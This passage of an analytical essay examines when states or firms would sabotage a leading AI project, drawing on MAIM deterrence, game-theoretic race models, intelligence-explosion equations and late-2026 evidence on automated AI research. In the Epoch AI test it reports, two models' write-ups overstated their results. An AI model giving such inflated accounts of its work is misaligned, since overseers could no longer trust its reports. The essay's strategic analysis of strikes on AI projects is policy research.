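Delayed disclosure is simpler. Everyone publishes its progress, but only after a time L, so a saboteur always works from old information. The delay also limits how large a secret lead can become. In the 2026 model of two AI firms described earlier, that lead is L × (1 − g), where g is the slower speed as a share of full speed. If the players can tolerate a hidden lead of at most D, the delay must satisfy

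L ≤ D / (1 − g)

If a lead of one month is tolerable, results can stay secret for two months when the slower speed is half of full speed, and for five months when it is 80% of full speed. But a delay long enough to protect the leader may be too long for deterrence. In the three-player game, a delay of one round hides the first-round ranking until the contest is over. This stops rivals from singling out the leader, although they may still hit it by chance. However, a rival that needs the ranking to decide whether to strike learns it too late.

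Developers can also disclose their safeguards while keeping their position secret. For example, they can publish how they protect their models from theft, who can halt a training run, and what tests a model must pass before staff may use it. If somebody can check these claims, a laggard that fears an accident has less reason to sabotage the leader. The disclosure doesn't change the motive of a laggard that simply does not want to lose. It also does little to support deterrence, because a well-guarded project can still be about to pass the limit.

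Safeguards can reveal a developer's position anyway. If a developer promises stricter protection once its models reach a certain capability, rivals will notice when the stricter protection begins. The developer could avoid this by introducing the protection well before it is needed, though this would slow its own work. Early protection would also help a leader worried about sabotage, since a project that is harder to damage is a less attractive target even when everyone knows it is ahead.

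## Sabotage in models of the AI race

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), which proposed mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), makes the best-known argument that a leading AI project would become a target for sabotage. Formal models of the AI race mostly leave sabotage out and study other choices, such as how fast to develop or when to release a system. Several still help show when sabotage would be worthwhile, because their equations imply how a setback would affect each side.

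### MAIM as prediction and recommendation

Under MAIM, the trigger for sabotage is a project that could give one state control over the others, rather than ordinary use of AI. Hendrycks and colleagues are most concerned about an "intelligence recursion", in which automated AI research speeds itself up until one state has superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

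Rivals have two reasons to strike the leading state's AI project instead of waiting to see how it turns out. If the leader loses control of its AI, everyone is in danger, and if it keeps control, it can dominate everyone else. Suppose a rival would lose 100 in the first case and 60 in the second, and that a strike has an even chance of stopping the project but means a certain loss of 20. The strike reduces the rival's expected loss from the project by 50 if the rival is sure the leader will lose control, and by 30 if it is sure the leader will keep it. Both reductions are larger than 20, so the rival can decide to strike without knowing which danger is more likely.

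A state under MAIM, like a laggard that fears the end of the race, can gain from a strike even if it has no hope of finishing first. But the calculation assumes that a successful strike ends the project. If the strike only delays the project, and the delay spares the state a quarter of its loss, the strike is worth 12.5 or 7.5 and the state no longer gains from it.

MAIM is partly a prediction and partly a set of recommendations. Hendrycks and colleagues call it the "default regime" because they think major states already have the motive and the means to sabotage one another's AI projects. They recommend measures to keep it stable, such as making clear in advance which acts would bring which response, building data centres away from cities, and allowing inspections. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) make the same distinction in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics. They expect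 states to threaten projects that seem to endanger their survival, and they propose ways to make such threats less dangerous.

It is easier to support the prediction that states will sabotage their rivals than the prediction that the threat of sabotage will make rivals hold back. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a similar regime and cites as precedents the Allied sabotage of Germany's nuclear programme and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's. Both precedents are attacks that were carried out, so they show that states are willing to commit sabotage but not that a threat would have been enough.

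According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, the regime is stable only if each side can see and sabotage the other's progress. It adds that states could improve both abilities, but if only one side improves, deterrence stops being mutual. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, warns that a small lead could grow quickly once one side automates AI research. The leader could then protect its lead by sabotaging its rivals' projects.

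### A game in which both sides sabotage

In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) models sabotage as a choice open to the United States and China in the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match humans across nearly all cognitive work. Root starts with a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by acting against the other, although both would be better off if neither did. Mutual cooperation produces the most economic growth, but in equilibrium both sides sabotage.

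For illustration, suppose each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both sabotage. If only one sabotages, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Sabotage then adds 1 to a player's payoff whatever the other does. The threat in MAIM has no equivalent here because the players move at the same time, so neither can make its sabotage depend on what the other has done.

Root then adds repeated play, pre-emptive strikes, and decisive "wonder weapons" that might follow an AGI breakthrough, and finds that each makes competition and instability worse. In the example, such a weapon might raise the lone saboteur's payoff from 4 to 6.

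Surprisingly, repetition makes matters worse. It usually helps cooperation, because a player that sabotages today loses the other's cooperation tomorrow. If the first attack leads to permanent mutual sabotage, cooperation in the example is stable as long as the players' patience, δ, is at least 1/3. With the decisive weapon, δ must be at least 0.6. A breakthrough could also end the game, which leaves less future cooperation to lose. If δ is 0.9 and the two sides are equally likely to make the breakthrough, cooperation breaks down when the chance of a breakthrough after each round is more than one in three.

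If a pre-emptive strike leaves the victim unable to retaliate, the attacker can get a payoff of at least 4 in every round, compared with 3 from cooperation, so a player would attack however patient it is.

The last version adds risks that accumulate, such as misuse, the spread of dangerous systems, and misalignment (AI pursuing goals its makers did not intend). Root finds that these risks could create the conditions for cooperation against proliferation. Suppose that in the original game, every outcome except mutual cooperation carries a risk that lowers each side's payoff by 2. Sabotaging a cooperative rival then yields 2, less than the 3 from mutual cooperation. But a side that expects sabotage still does better by sabotaging too, so cooperation also requires trust.

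The RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, presents a model in which cooperation can be stable if the harm from misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of being first.

### When the catastrophe cancels out

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that a shared catastrophe does not slow a race that is already under way. Tan's model covers pre-emptive deployment, in which a player releases AGI before its rival does, but not sabotage.

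Let V be the value of AGI, I the cost of deploying it, and S the share of the value that goes to the second player. The AGI is safe with probability π. Otherwise there is a catastrophe that costs each player D. The payoffs are

Deploying first = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Being second = SπV − (1 − π)D

The catastrophe appears in both lines, so it cancels out when a player compares them. Being first is better whenever

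V > I / ((1 − 2S)π)

Suppose AGI is safe 80% of the time, deploying it costs 8, and the winner takes its full value, V. The players race to deploy once V passes 10, whether a catastrophe would cost each player 100 or 1,000. If it would cost 100, the first to deploy expects a profit only when V is above 35. Tan calls the range between these two thresholds the "suicide region". When V is 20, for example, a player expects to lose 12 by deploying first, but does so because it would expect to lose 20 if the other player deployed first. If a catastrophe would cost 1,000, the region extends from 10 to 260.

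Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, in which a state that holds back can expect the peace to continue. Waiting is then worth 0, and the loss from a nuclear war does not cancel out. With the same numbers, a first strike would be worthwhile only if the prize exceeded 35.

Tan's result therefore depends on what a player expects to happen if it waits. At a value of 20, both players would be better off if neither deployed, since each would get 0. Tan assumes that the rival is accelerating anyway, whereas Abraham and colleagues study the earlier choice of whether to race.

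A player who thinks its own system is safer has a further reason to hurry. If its AGI would be safe 80% of the time and its rival's 70%, and a catastrophe would do 100 units of damage, being first reduces the expected damage by 10. This "saviour premium" alone exceeds the cost of deployment, so the player would deploy even a system with no economic value.

If sabotage were added to Tan's model, the size of the catastrophe would again affect the players' decisions. If the second player could permanently stop the first from deploying, and then did not deploy either, it would avoid an expected loss of (1 − π)D. This is 20 if D, the loss from a catastrophe, is 100, and 200 if D is 1,000. A larger D would therefore make sabotage more attractive, but it would not make either player deploy later. The saboteur would still have to act before V reached 10, because its rival would deploy at that point.

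Even a temporary setback could help. In Tan's model, the chance that AGI is safe rises with the time τ spent on safety research:

π(τ) = 1 − e^(−λτ)

If λ is 0.5 per year, AGI deployed after two years is safe 63% of the time, and AGI deployed after three is safe 78% of the time. If a catastrophe reduces payoffs by 100, a one-year delay adds about 14 to the expected payoff of the player who expects to be second. This holds only if the sabotaged developer uses the extra year for safety research, and a developer trying to recover lost time may cut that research instead.

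One of Tan's remedies is to share the prize. In the first example, where a catastrophe means a loss of 100, the equations imply that the suicide region disappears if the second player gets about 42% of the value. Sharing the prize also weakens the motive for sabotage in the points race, so it could reduce both dangers.

### Pacing and hidden progress

Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the 2026 model of two AI firms described earlier, tracks each firm's capabilities and a safety threshold. Each firm can race at full speed, slow down or pause, while the threshold advances at a speed g that is slower than full speed. A disaster that ends both firms' profits becomes possible when the more capable firm passes the threshold.

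A firm's own development at full speed raises its profit at a rate α, while its rival's development lowers it at a rate β. Suppose α is 30% a year, β is 10%, safety advances at a fraction g = 0.5 of full speed, and the disaster rate beyond the threshold is constant. If the disaster rate is below (1 − g)(α − β), here 10% a year, the firms cannot sustain a permanent slowdown to the safe speed. If it is above (1 − g)α, here 15%, racing at every position is not an equilibrium. Between these two rates, the firms may either race or pace themselves, depending on what each expects of the other.

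In the pacing equilibrium, the follower always works at full speed. The leader may race for a while, but if safety is not too far behind, the leader then waits for the follower or the threshold to catch up. In that case the follower has little need for sabotage, because the leader gives up its advantage voluntarily.

Pacing is harder to sustain if firms see each other's models only when those models become public, because a firm can then build the hidden lead described earlier. The table shows the longest delay that allows pacing in the example if the firms discount future profits at 25% a year.

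| Disaster rate beyond the safety threshold | Longest delay that allows pacing |
|---|---|
| 10.5% a year | 8 months |
| 11% | 17 months |
| 12% | 39 months |
| 15% or more | Any delay |

When the risk is barely high enough to justify restraint, even a short gap between internal and public models makes cheating worthwhile. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could reveal their internal progress earlier, for instance through outside evaluators who work inside the company.

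In this model, a firm punishes a rival's cheating by starting to race as well. This does not remove the cheat's lead, and it exposes the punisher to the same disaster. A strike that destroyed the hidden lead would remove the reason for building one, so firms might be able to pace themselves despite longer delays. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* notes that others have proposed using threats to data centres to sustain cooperation between the United States and China, but it does not model such threats.

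*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies firms that can stop but not restart. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race ends by the time the disaster rate reaches the rate at which further progress raises profit. For example, if progress raises a firm's profit by 30% a year whatever its rival does, and the disaster rate starts at zero and rises by 3 percentage points a year, the race ends after ten years.

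In Fudenberg and Koh's model, disaster also harms both firms, but the threat restrains them because one firm can influence the other by stopping. Once the risk is high enough, a firm that sees its rival stop prefers to stop too. Tan's players cannot count on that response. If Fudenberg and Koh's firms are too slow to detect that a rival has stopped, they too may race until disaster strikes. But faster detection doesn't always help, because it can tempt each firm to wait for the other to stop first.

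### When states would choose a moratorium

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) ask when two states would each choose to pause the development of superintelligence. Each state chooses once, either to race or to pause. Racing improves its chance of winning, but if it wins, it has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI, which would harm both states.

The table applies the model's equations to a race in which the winner takes everything and a small advantage in capability matters a lot. The first column gives the harm from losing control as a multiple of the value of winning safely. The frontrunner in the last column would win 88% of the time if both competitors paused.

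| Cost of losing control | States level | Frontrunner well ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both race | Both race |
| 1.5 | Both race | Frontrunner pauses, laggard races |
| 5 | Both pause or both race | Both pause |
| 10 | Both pause | Both pause |

A moratorium is therefore in both states' interests if they consider losing control bad enough. Roussel and colleagues argue that this is becoming more likely, citing expert warnings, opinion polls, and the creation of government AI safety institutes. These show growing concern but do not measure how much a government would give up to avoid the risk.

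The model has no sabotage, but it implies that setting back the frontrunner can leave the laggard worse off. When the harm from losing control is 1.5, the frontrunner pauses, the laggard races, and the laggard has a 38% chance of winning. If sabotage made the states level before they chose, the frontrunner would race too. The laggard's chance of winning would rise to 50%, but the chance of losing control would rise from about 6% to 15%. The laggard's expected payoff would fall from 0.24 to 0.20, even if the sabotage cost nothing.

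Some experimental evidence suggests that laggards take more risks. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, participants' position in the race helped predict whether they chose the faster, unsafe option. This finding is tentative, because the researchers looked for it only after their planned comparisons had shown no effect. Participants also could not set each other back, so the experiment cannot show whether they would have preferred sabotage to risk-taking.

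Roussel and colleagues list the single choice as a limitation of their model, since real states could change course during the race. The next table compares how the models treat progress and sabotage.

| Model | Does progress enter as a position? | Is sabotage an action? | Can players time it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | Not in the one-shot game; later versions add breakthroughs and accumulated risk | Yes | A later version allows pre-emptive strikes |
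| Tan | Partly, through the value of AGI and the time spent on safety | No, players choose when to deploy | No |
| *Cooperating against Catastrophe* | Yes, as each firm's capability and its distance from the safety threshold | No, players choose their speed | No |
| Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin* | Yes, as the time each firm has spent developing | No, players choose when to stop | No |
| Roussel and colleagues | Only as a fixed gap | No, players race or pause | No |

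The models that follow each firm's progress leave out sabotage, so they cannot show whether a laggard would strike early or wait. Bas and Coe's work on preventive war comes closer to addressing that question, but it concerns nuclear programmes.

### Whether threats speed up the leader or provoke war

A threat of sabotage can make a leader speed up instead of stop. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by a RAND researcher, warns that a state can escape the threat by reaching superintelligence before anyone strikes. The researcher also doubts that MAIM's threat is credible or has a clear threshold.

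Suppose a leader needs 12 months to finish at normal speed, or 6 months if it spends an extra 10. Finishing is worth 100, stopping is worth 40, and a successful strike would end the project and leave the leader with a loss of 50. Each month before the finish, there is a 5% chance of such a strike. At normal speed, the leader has a 54% chance of finishing and an expected payoff of 31, so it would rather stop. Hurrying raises the chance to 74% and the expected payoff to 50 after the extra spending, so the leader hurries instead. The threat makes the leader stop only if the monthly chance of a successful strike is above about 6.5%.

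Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, view deterrence more favourably, arguing that successful mutual deterrence slows both sides and so prevents a race. This answers the objection if the leader believes it cannot outrun the threat. They also stress that states must share certain beliefs for MAIM to work. If a government does not realise that its rivals see its project as a mortal danger, it may carry on until they attack.

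The other objection is that sabotage could start a war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that AI projects may become hard to damage covertly, especially if AI systems help defend them. States would then have to rely on threats of missile attacks. One state might bomb a data centre because it wrongly believed a rival was training a dangerous system there, and set off a nuclear crisis.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that an unrestrained race also increases the risk of nuclear war, because states that expect a rival to gain complete dominance have a reason to attack first. Katzke and Futerman, in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), mention a war game about the race to superintelligence in which the runners-up regularly turned to military conflict. The results of such exercises depend on how the organisers set them up, and real laggards have other options. Katzke and Futerman add that a rival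 might steal the leader's research to keep up, which would make an attack less necessary but bring the end of the race closer.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not claim to know whether deterrence or racing carries the greater risk of war. They are also uncertain which carries the greater risk of misalignment, because deterrence could give researchers more time to make AI safe but could also encourage states to train systems to seek power over their rivals.

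They prefer international cooperation, with ways to verify and enforce agreements. They think others can influence whether a state races, partly because one state's racing can persuade its rivals that they must race too. In their example, each state gets a payoff of 3 if neither races and 1 if both do. A state that races alone also gets 3, because they doubt that winning would bring complete dominance, and its rival gets 0. A state therefore gains from racing only if the other is racing too, and a threat that lowers the payoff from racing even slightly could lead states to hold back.

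They expect any such restraint to be temporary, because better algorithms and hardware will eventually let developers surpass today's most advanced systems without large data centres. Threats to those data centres will then no longer hold developers back.

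## Self-sustaining AI progress and the closing window

Some writers on AI expect a phase of the race after which sabotage can no longer stop the leader, much as Ehud Barak expected Iran to enter a "zone of immunity". In this phase, AI systems develop better AI systems with little or no human labour. The argument has three premises:

1. Automated AI research feeds on itself, because each new system speeds up work on the next.
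2. The leader's advantage then grows faster than rivals can close it.
3. As the advantage grows, rivals can achieve less by disrupting the leader's work.

If all three are true, a rival that wants to stop the leader must act before this phase or early in it.

### How AI research could feed on itself

I. J. Good proposed the idea in 1965. A machine that surpassed people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so it could design an even better one. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out the feedback in an equation that economists adapted from models of technological growth:

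Ȧ = δ × (C × A)^λ × A^(1−β)

A is the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much research it does per unit of computing power. C is computing power, so C × A is total AI labour. Ȧ is how fast A improves, and δ is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1 because researchers working at the same time partly repeat each other's work. β is above zero because ideas get harder to find. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives the example of removing duplicated text from training data, an easy gain that developers have already used up.

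Suppose the leader gets no more computers, so C is fixed. More efficient software then supplies more labour, but the remaining ideas are harder to find. The net effect on growth depends on λ/β, the number of times efficiency doubles when total research input doubles. If this ratio is one, efficiency grows at a constant percentage rate. Growth speeds up if the ratio is above one and slows down if it is below one.

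A return above one makes progress accelerate, but its speed also depends on how long the first doubling takes. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, the return is 1.2, and each doubling of efficiency takes about 7% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes a year, ten doublings, which make the software about a thousand times as efficient, take seven and a half years. If automation adds so much labour that the first doubling takes a month, the same gain takes seven and a half months. If β is 0.75 instead, the return is 0.8 and progress slows. If the first doubling then takes a year, the tenth takes more than two and a half years.

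The equation assumes that every improvement feeds back instantly, but a developer has to build a new system before it can help with the next. Ord calls the time each round of this loop takes the "generation time". In a model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, AI researchers double the speed of computers in two years, then work twice as fast and double it again in one year, then in six months, and so on, so that computing speed becomes infinite after four years. Ord shows that this kind of growth is impossible if generation times have a lower limit, however large the gain from each generation. He thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can shrink to almost nothing.

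Growth could still be faster than exponential, but it would come in steps. If a generation takes three months, a rival that needs two months to respond might do so before the next system arrives.

### Whether the return is above one

Tadepalli, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), objects that in a model with only one kind of progress, enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. In such a model, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates efficiency from capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all.

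Progress speeds up only if AI efficiency and capability both improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit overall progress. If only capability improves, the same computers have to cover more tasks, and the supply of AI labour does not grow.

Tadepalli estimates the return for efficiency from recent trends. The computing power AI software needs for a given task falls by a factor of about 2.5 a year, while the leading developers' research staff grows by a factor of about 2.4. The ratio of these growth rates gives a return of 1.07, barely enough to keep progress going.

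Capability is harder to measure. Tadepalli uses data from the evaluation organisation METR on the longest tasks that AI can complete half the time, with length measured by how long a skilled person takes. This length doubled about every 131 days from 2023 to 2025, and Tadepalli estimates that each doubling automates about 60% of the research work that still needs people. After removing the part of this trend due to more computing power, Tadepalli calculates a return of 3.45 for capability, well above the required level.

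Both figures are uncertain. Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the range of published evidence, and progress became self-sustaining in 49% of them. Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability of self-sustaining progress, because the data are noisy and come from the past. Efficiency had the lower return in 80% of the simulations, so low returns to efficiency are more likely than low returns to capability to stop progress from accelerating.

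The table compares Tadepalli's estimate for efficiency with earlier estimates that Tadepalli collected. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, published those by Eth and Davidson and by Davidson and Houlden. Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, published those by Erdil and colleagues and by Ho and Whitfill.

| Estimate | Evidence | Central value | Range |
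|---|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli | Recent AI models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields of software | – | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |

Most of the central values are above one, but most of the ranges extend below it. The estimates also come largely from periods when people did the research, so they may not hold once AI does it. According to Tadepalli, better data on how fast efficiency is improving would help most to settle the question.

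### Computing power as a bottleneck

Tadepalli counts only the computing power that runs AI researchers. Developers also need computers to test ideas, and they can see the value of some ideas only in very large experiments. Suppose each test occupies a tenth of a developer's computers for a month. The developer can then run only ten tests a month, whether it has a thousand AI researchers or a million, though more researchers may choose better tests.

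*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates how easily research labour can replace computing power. In the baseline model, labour replaces it easily, so progress could speed up without more computing power. In a second model, which accounts for the growing size of experiments at the frontier, extra labour is almost useless unless computing power grows with it. Data on developers' computing power and wages were limited, so the results do not show which model is right.

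*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) takes a middle position in its model of technology in general. Research effort depends on cognitive labour to the power of 0.7 and on physical labour and equipment to the power of 0.3, so a thousandfold increase in cognitive labour alone would multiply research effort by about 126. In the model, the physical inputs slow progress without stopping it. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that there could be lags of a few years before more AI research leads to new technology.

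### Where automation stood in late 2026

CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a July 2025 expert workshop, describes some observers who saw the use of AI in AI research as a sign that full automation was coming and others who saw it as a mundane extension of existing software tools. By late 2026 AI was doing far more of the research, but the evidence on whether progress had sped up was still mixed.

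Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the October safety report on a new model, reports no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development. It also reports that AI was automating some components of the work but that people were still involved. According to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), AI wrote more than 75% of the company's production code, yet about 88% of code changes still needed repeated human guidance or contributions. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that the company credited the new model's above-trend score to more computing power and organisational investment.

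A company can automate most of its coding without speeding up its research much. Suppose coding takes 30% of a research project's time and AI makes it ten times faster. The project still takes 73% as long as before, and nearly all of that time goes to experiments, decisions and waiting.

In an interview published on 29 November, however, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent progress and faster releases. The term covers any use of AI to help build its successors. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) notes that Kavukcuoglu did not claim the process runs on its own.

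The October finding and the November statement can both be true. AI may be doing a lot of work that only offsets the growing difficulty of finding ideas, as the equation predicts if the return is close to one. Releases can also become more frequent without capability growing faster. Google launched four Gemini 4 models in five weeks, but they were variants with different trade-offs between speed and depth. An executive also has commercial reasons to describe the company's progress favourably.

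Other developers have described heavy use of AI in their research. Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, argued in *Automating AI Research* that AI could already automate a major component of AI development and was speeding up everyone who worked on it. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had carried out the later stages of training for a smaller model, Luna, from a fairly loose instruction. It also reported Anthropic's estimate that people made less than 10% of the decisions about the direction of its research. Those decisions could still include the most important ones. Anthropic said in June that full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its successor without human help, had not yet happened.

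Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) tested whether models could devise a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both models' write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task, even though the method was not new to them.

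Models are changing quickly, so newer agents may do better. But none of this evidence shows that any developer's progress had become self-sustaining by the end of 2026.

### How acceleration would widen a lead

Faster progress increases a leader's advantage in capability even if the time lag between leader and rival stays the same. Suppose a rival follows the leader's path six months later. If AI capability doubles every six months, the leader is twice as capable as the rival. If it doubles every month, the leader is 64 times as capable. Ord warns that this would make a winner-take-all outcome more likely.

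A very short lead would still give little advantage. If capability doubles every month, a one-week lead makes the leader only about 18% more capable. IAPS similarly argues that a country would not gain supremacy simply by reaching superintelligence a week before its rival, because supremacy depends on the gap in capabilities.

Theft could also close the gap. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) mentions the view that espionage would make any advantage short-lived. A laggard that expects to copy the leader's models has less need to sabotage them. But if it has fewer computers, it would soon fall behind again and have to keep stealing new versions. In the equation, a rival with the leader's software and half its computers has half the AI labour, and with a λ of 0.6 its efficiency grows about a third more slowly.

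IAPS argues that a very fast phase of self-sustaining progress could take rivals by surprise, while a very slow one might never give the leader a decisive advantage. Rivals therefore have both a reason to strike and the time to do it somewhere between these extremes. IAPS thinks a phase lasting months to years would probably give them time to notice.

### What would close the window

Sabotage would be less effective if copies of the leader's model existed in many places, because the leader could lose one site without losing the software. Even during training, a developer can return to an earlier version it knows is sound. This is one reason *Refining MAIM*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that does not represent the views of the institute as a whole, expects sabotage to delay a project rather than stop it.

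A stored copy does no research, however, until somebody runs it. Automated AI research would need enough computers to run thousands of AI researchers, plus power, cooling and a supply of chips. IAPS notes that computing power is now highly centralised and therefore vulnerable. A developer could move to hardened underground sites or spread its training over many locations, but either would take time and money, and rivals could catch up in the meantime.

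Rising efficiency would gradually weaken this dependence. The amount of AI labour is C × A, so when efficiency doubles, half as many computers can do the same work. After ten doublings, about a thousandth as many would be enough. An attack that would have halted the project at the start of the phase might then only slow it.

If large experiments are the bottleneck, a developer cannot replace the missing computers with better AI researchers. Progress would then speed up less, and the leader would remain exposed to sabotage for longer. The premise that AI research accelerates itself and the premise that sabotage stops working therefore both depend partly on how quickly software can improve without data centres.

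Better defence could close the window too. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI can help both protect and attack computer systems. The leader would have the better AI, so its defences might improve faster than a laggard's means of attack. This advantage would be greatest in software, because AI can find weaknesses in a network quickly, but it takes much longer to build new power stations or replace a damaged supply of specialised chips.

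The lead could also become too large for sabotage to erase, even if every attack succeeded. A three-month delay would erase a two-month lead but leave most of a two-year lead intact. Such a large lead may still have limited value. IAPS argues that even an early superintelligence would struggle to disable a rival's entire nuclear arsenal, which would leave the rival able to threaten the leader outside the race.

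### When an early strike pays

The points race shows how much the window has to close before a laggard should strike early instead of saving its strike under the last-step rule. Suppose both players need two more steps, the prize is worth V, and the laggard has one strike that costs c. The strike works with probability p₂ now and p₁ once the leader has one step left.

A strike that works now moves the race from (2,2) to (3,2) and raises the laggard's chance of winning from 50% to 68.75%. With a prize of 100, the laggard can therefore expect 50 + 18.75p₂ − c. If it waits for the leader's last step, it can expect 50 + 18.75p₁ − ¾c, because one time in four it finishes the race before it needs the strike. Striking early is better when

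p₂ − p₁ > 4c / (3V)

This comparison assumes that p₁ is above 4c/V, since otherwise a strike at the last step would not be worthwhile. If c is 12, that threshold is 48%, and striking early is better if the chance of success will fall by more than 16 percentage points. The table assumes that a strike now has a 90% chance of success.

| Chance that a last-step strike works | Expected payoff from striking at once | Expected payoff from waiting |
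|---|---|---|
| 90% | 54.9 | 57.9 |
| 80% | 54.9 | 56.0 |
| 70% | 54.9 | 54.1 |
| 50% | 54.9 | 50.4 |
| 40% | 54.9 | 50.0 |

In the last row, a laggard that waits never strikes. When p₁ is this low, the laggard strikes immediately if p₂ is above 64% and otherwise never strikes.

If the cost of a strike is low, waiting saves less, so a smaller fall is enough. At a cost of 3, the fall only has to exceed four percentage points.

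A leader would therefore do best to put its defences in place before rivals learn of them. In the second row of the table, the laggard waits and the leader wins 35% of the time. If the laggard knows that the leader is preparing defences that will lower p₁ to 70%, it strikes at once and the leader's chance of winning falls to 33%. If the defences instead work immediately and lower both probabilities by ten points, the laggard waits and the leader's chance rises to 37%.

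Acceleration can close the window even if strikes always work. Suppose the leader automates its research once it has one step left, and from then on wins each round 80% of the time. Without a strike, the laggard at (2,2) has a 32% chance of winning. The best time to strike, again at a cost of 12, depends on whether a late strike also destroys the automation.

| What a late strike destroys | Expected payoff from striking at once | Expected payoff from waiting for the last step |
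|---|---|---|
| One step and the automation | 44 | 47 |
| One step only | 44 | 33 |

If a strike eliminates the leader's automation, the odds in each round become even again, and the laggard does better by waiting to strike. If the leader keeps the automation, it soon makes up the lost step, and a late strike at (1,2) leaves the laggard worse off than not striking. A strike that removes the leader's computers may be closer to the first case, while one that destroys recent work but leaves copies of the automated researchers is closer to the second.

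### Whether months are enough

Dan Hendrycks, who helped propose MAIM, disputes that rivals would have to strike before the phase begins. In a post quoted in MIRI's essay, he says that fully automated research by thousands of AI systems, for example, would "likely take months and be discernible and disruptable through sabotage". If he is right, a state can wait until the phase is under way and so avoid attacking a project that would never have reached it.

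According to MIRI's essay, however, this is the latest a state could react, and it leaves little room for error. Some people also think the phase could move too fast for anyone to identify it and respond. In the war games about superintelligence that the essay describes, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed both but stopped neither. A state that expects its rival to dominate it permanently may gain too little from such a delay.

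A few months can be enough only if a state is ready in advance. Suppose the phase lasts eight months, and a rival needs two months to notice it, two to decide and three to prepare. That leaves one month to strike, or four if the rival has prepared beforehand. If the phase lasts only four months, an unprepared rival is too late.

Gradual escalation takes up more of this time. IAPS suggests that a state could start with minor sabotage to show its rival how seriously it takes the matter and give the rival a chance to back down before a war begins. If each stage takes a month to carry out and assess, three stages take three months. A state that fears the window is closing may skip the milder stages, which makes war more likely.

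Even a rival that notices the phase may not respond. IAPS notes that spies can track a rival's current work more easily than anyone can predict the effects of a new technology. It also reports that influential people in China are more likely than those in the United States to doubt that today's methods will lead to superintelligence. IAPS estimates about a 25% chance that sabotage or the threat of it will slow AI development by at least six months. This combines its rough estimates that China will expect to lose nearly all its power (70%), that it will then act (60%), and that the United States will back down (60%).

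Fear of a closing window can prompt an early strike even if the window is not closing. Rendall and colleagues warn that even unjustified worries about a rival's first strike might make states quick to attack in a crisis. In the points race, the laggard acts on its own estimate of p₁. If it believes that late strikes will work only 70% of the time when the true figure is 90%, it strikes at once and gives up 3 in expected payoff.

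MIRI's essay recommends moving the limit to a much earlier point, such as the production of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. These are easier to monitor than research inside a company, and a rival that acted then would not have to win a race against automated AI. But the limit would also hold back harmless and useful AI. A state that used force to impose it in late 2026 would have been attacking developers whose progress was not self-sustaining and, on Tadepalli's estimates, might never become so without more computers.

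## Timing when the decisive threshold is uncertain or absent

A laggard can wait until the leader's last step to strike only if it knows which step is the last. In the race to build advanced AI, nobody knows how much automation would make AI research self-sustaining, or whether passing that point would settle the race. The best time to strike depends on what the laggard is uncertain about.

| Situation | Example | Effect on timing |
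|---|---|---|
| The laggard knows the threshold and the leader's position | The ordinary points race | It waits for the last step |
| The laggard knows the leader's position, but nobody knows the threshold | The level of automation at which AI progress sustains itself | It may strike earlier |
| The laggard knows the threshold but not the leader's position | Iran's uranium stock after inspectors lost access | It strikes on suspicion or tries to find out more |
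| No threshold exists | An economic or military advantage that grows a little every month | No moment stands out |

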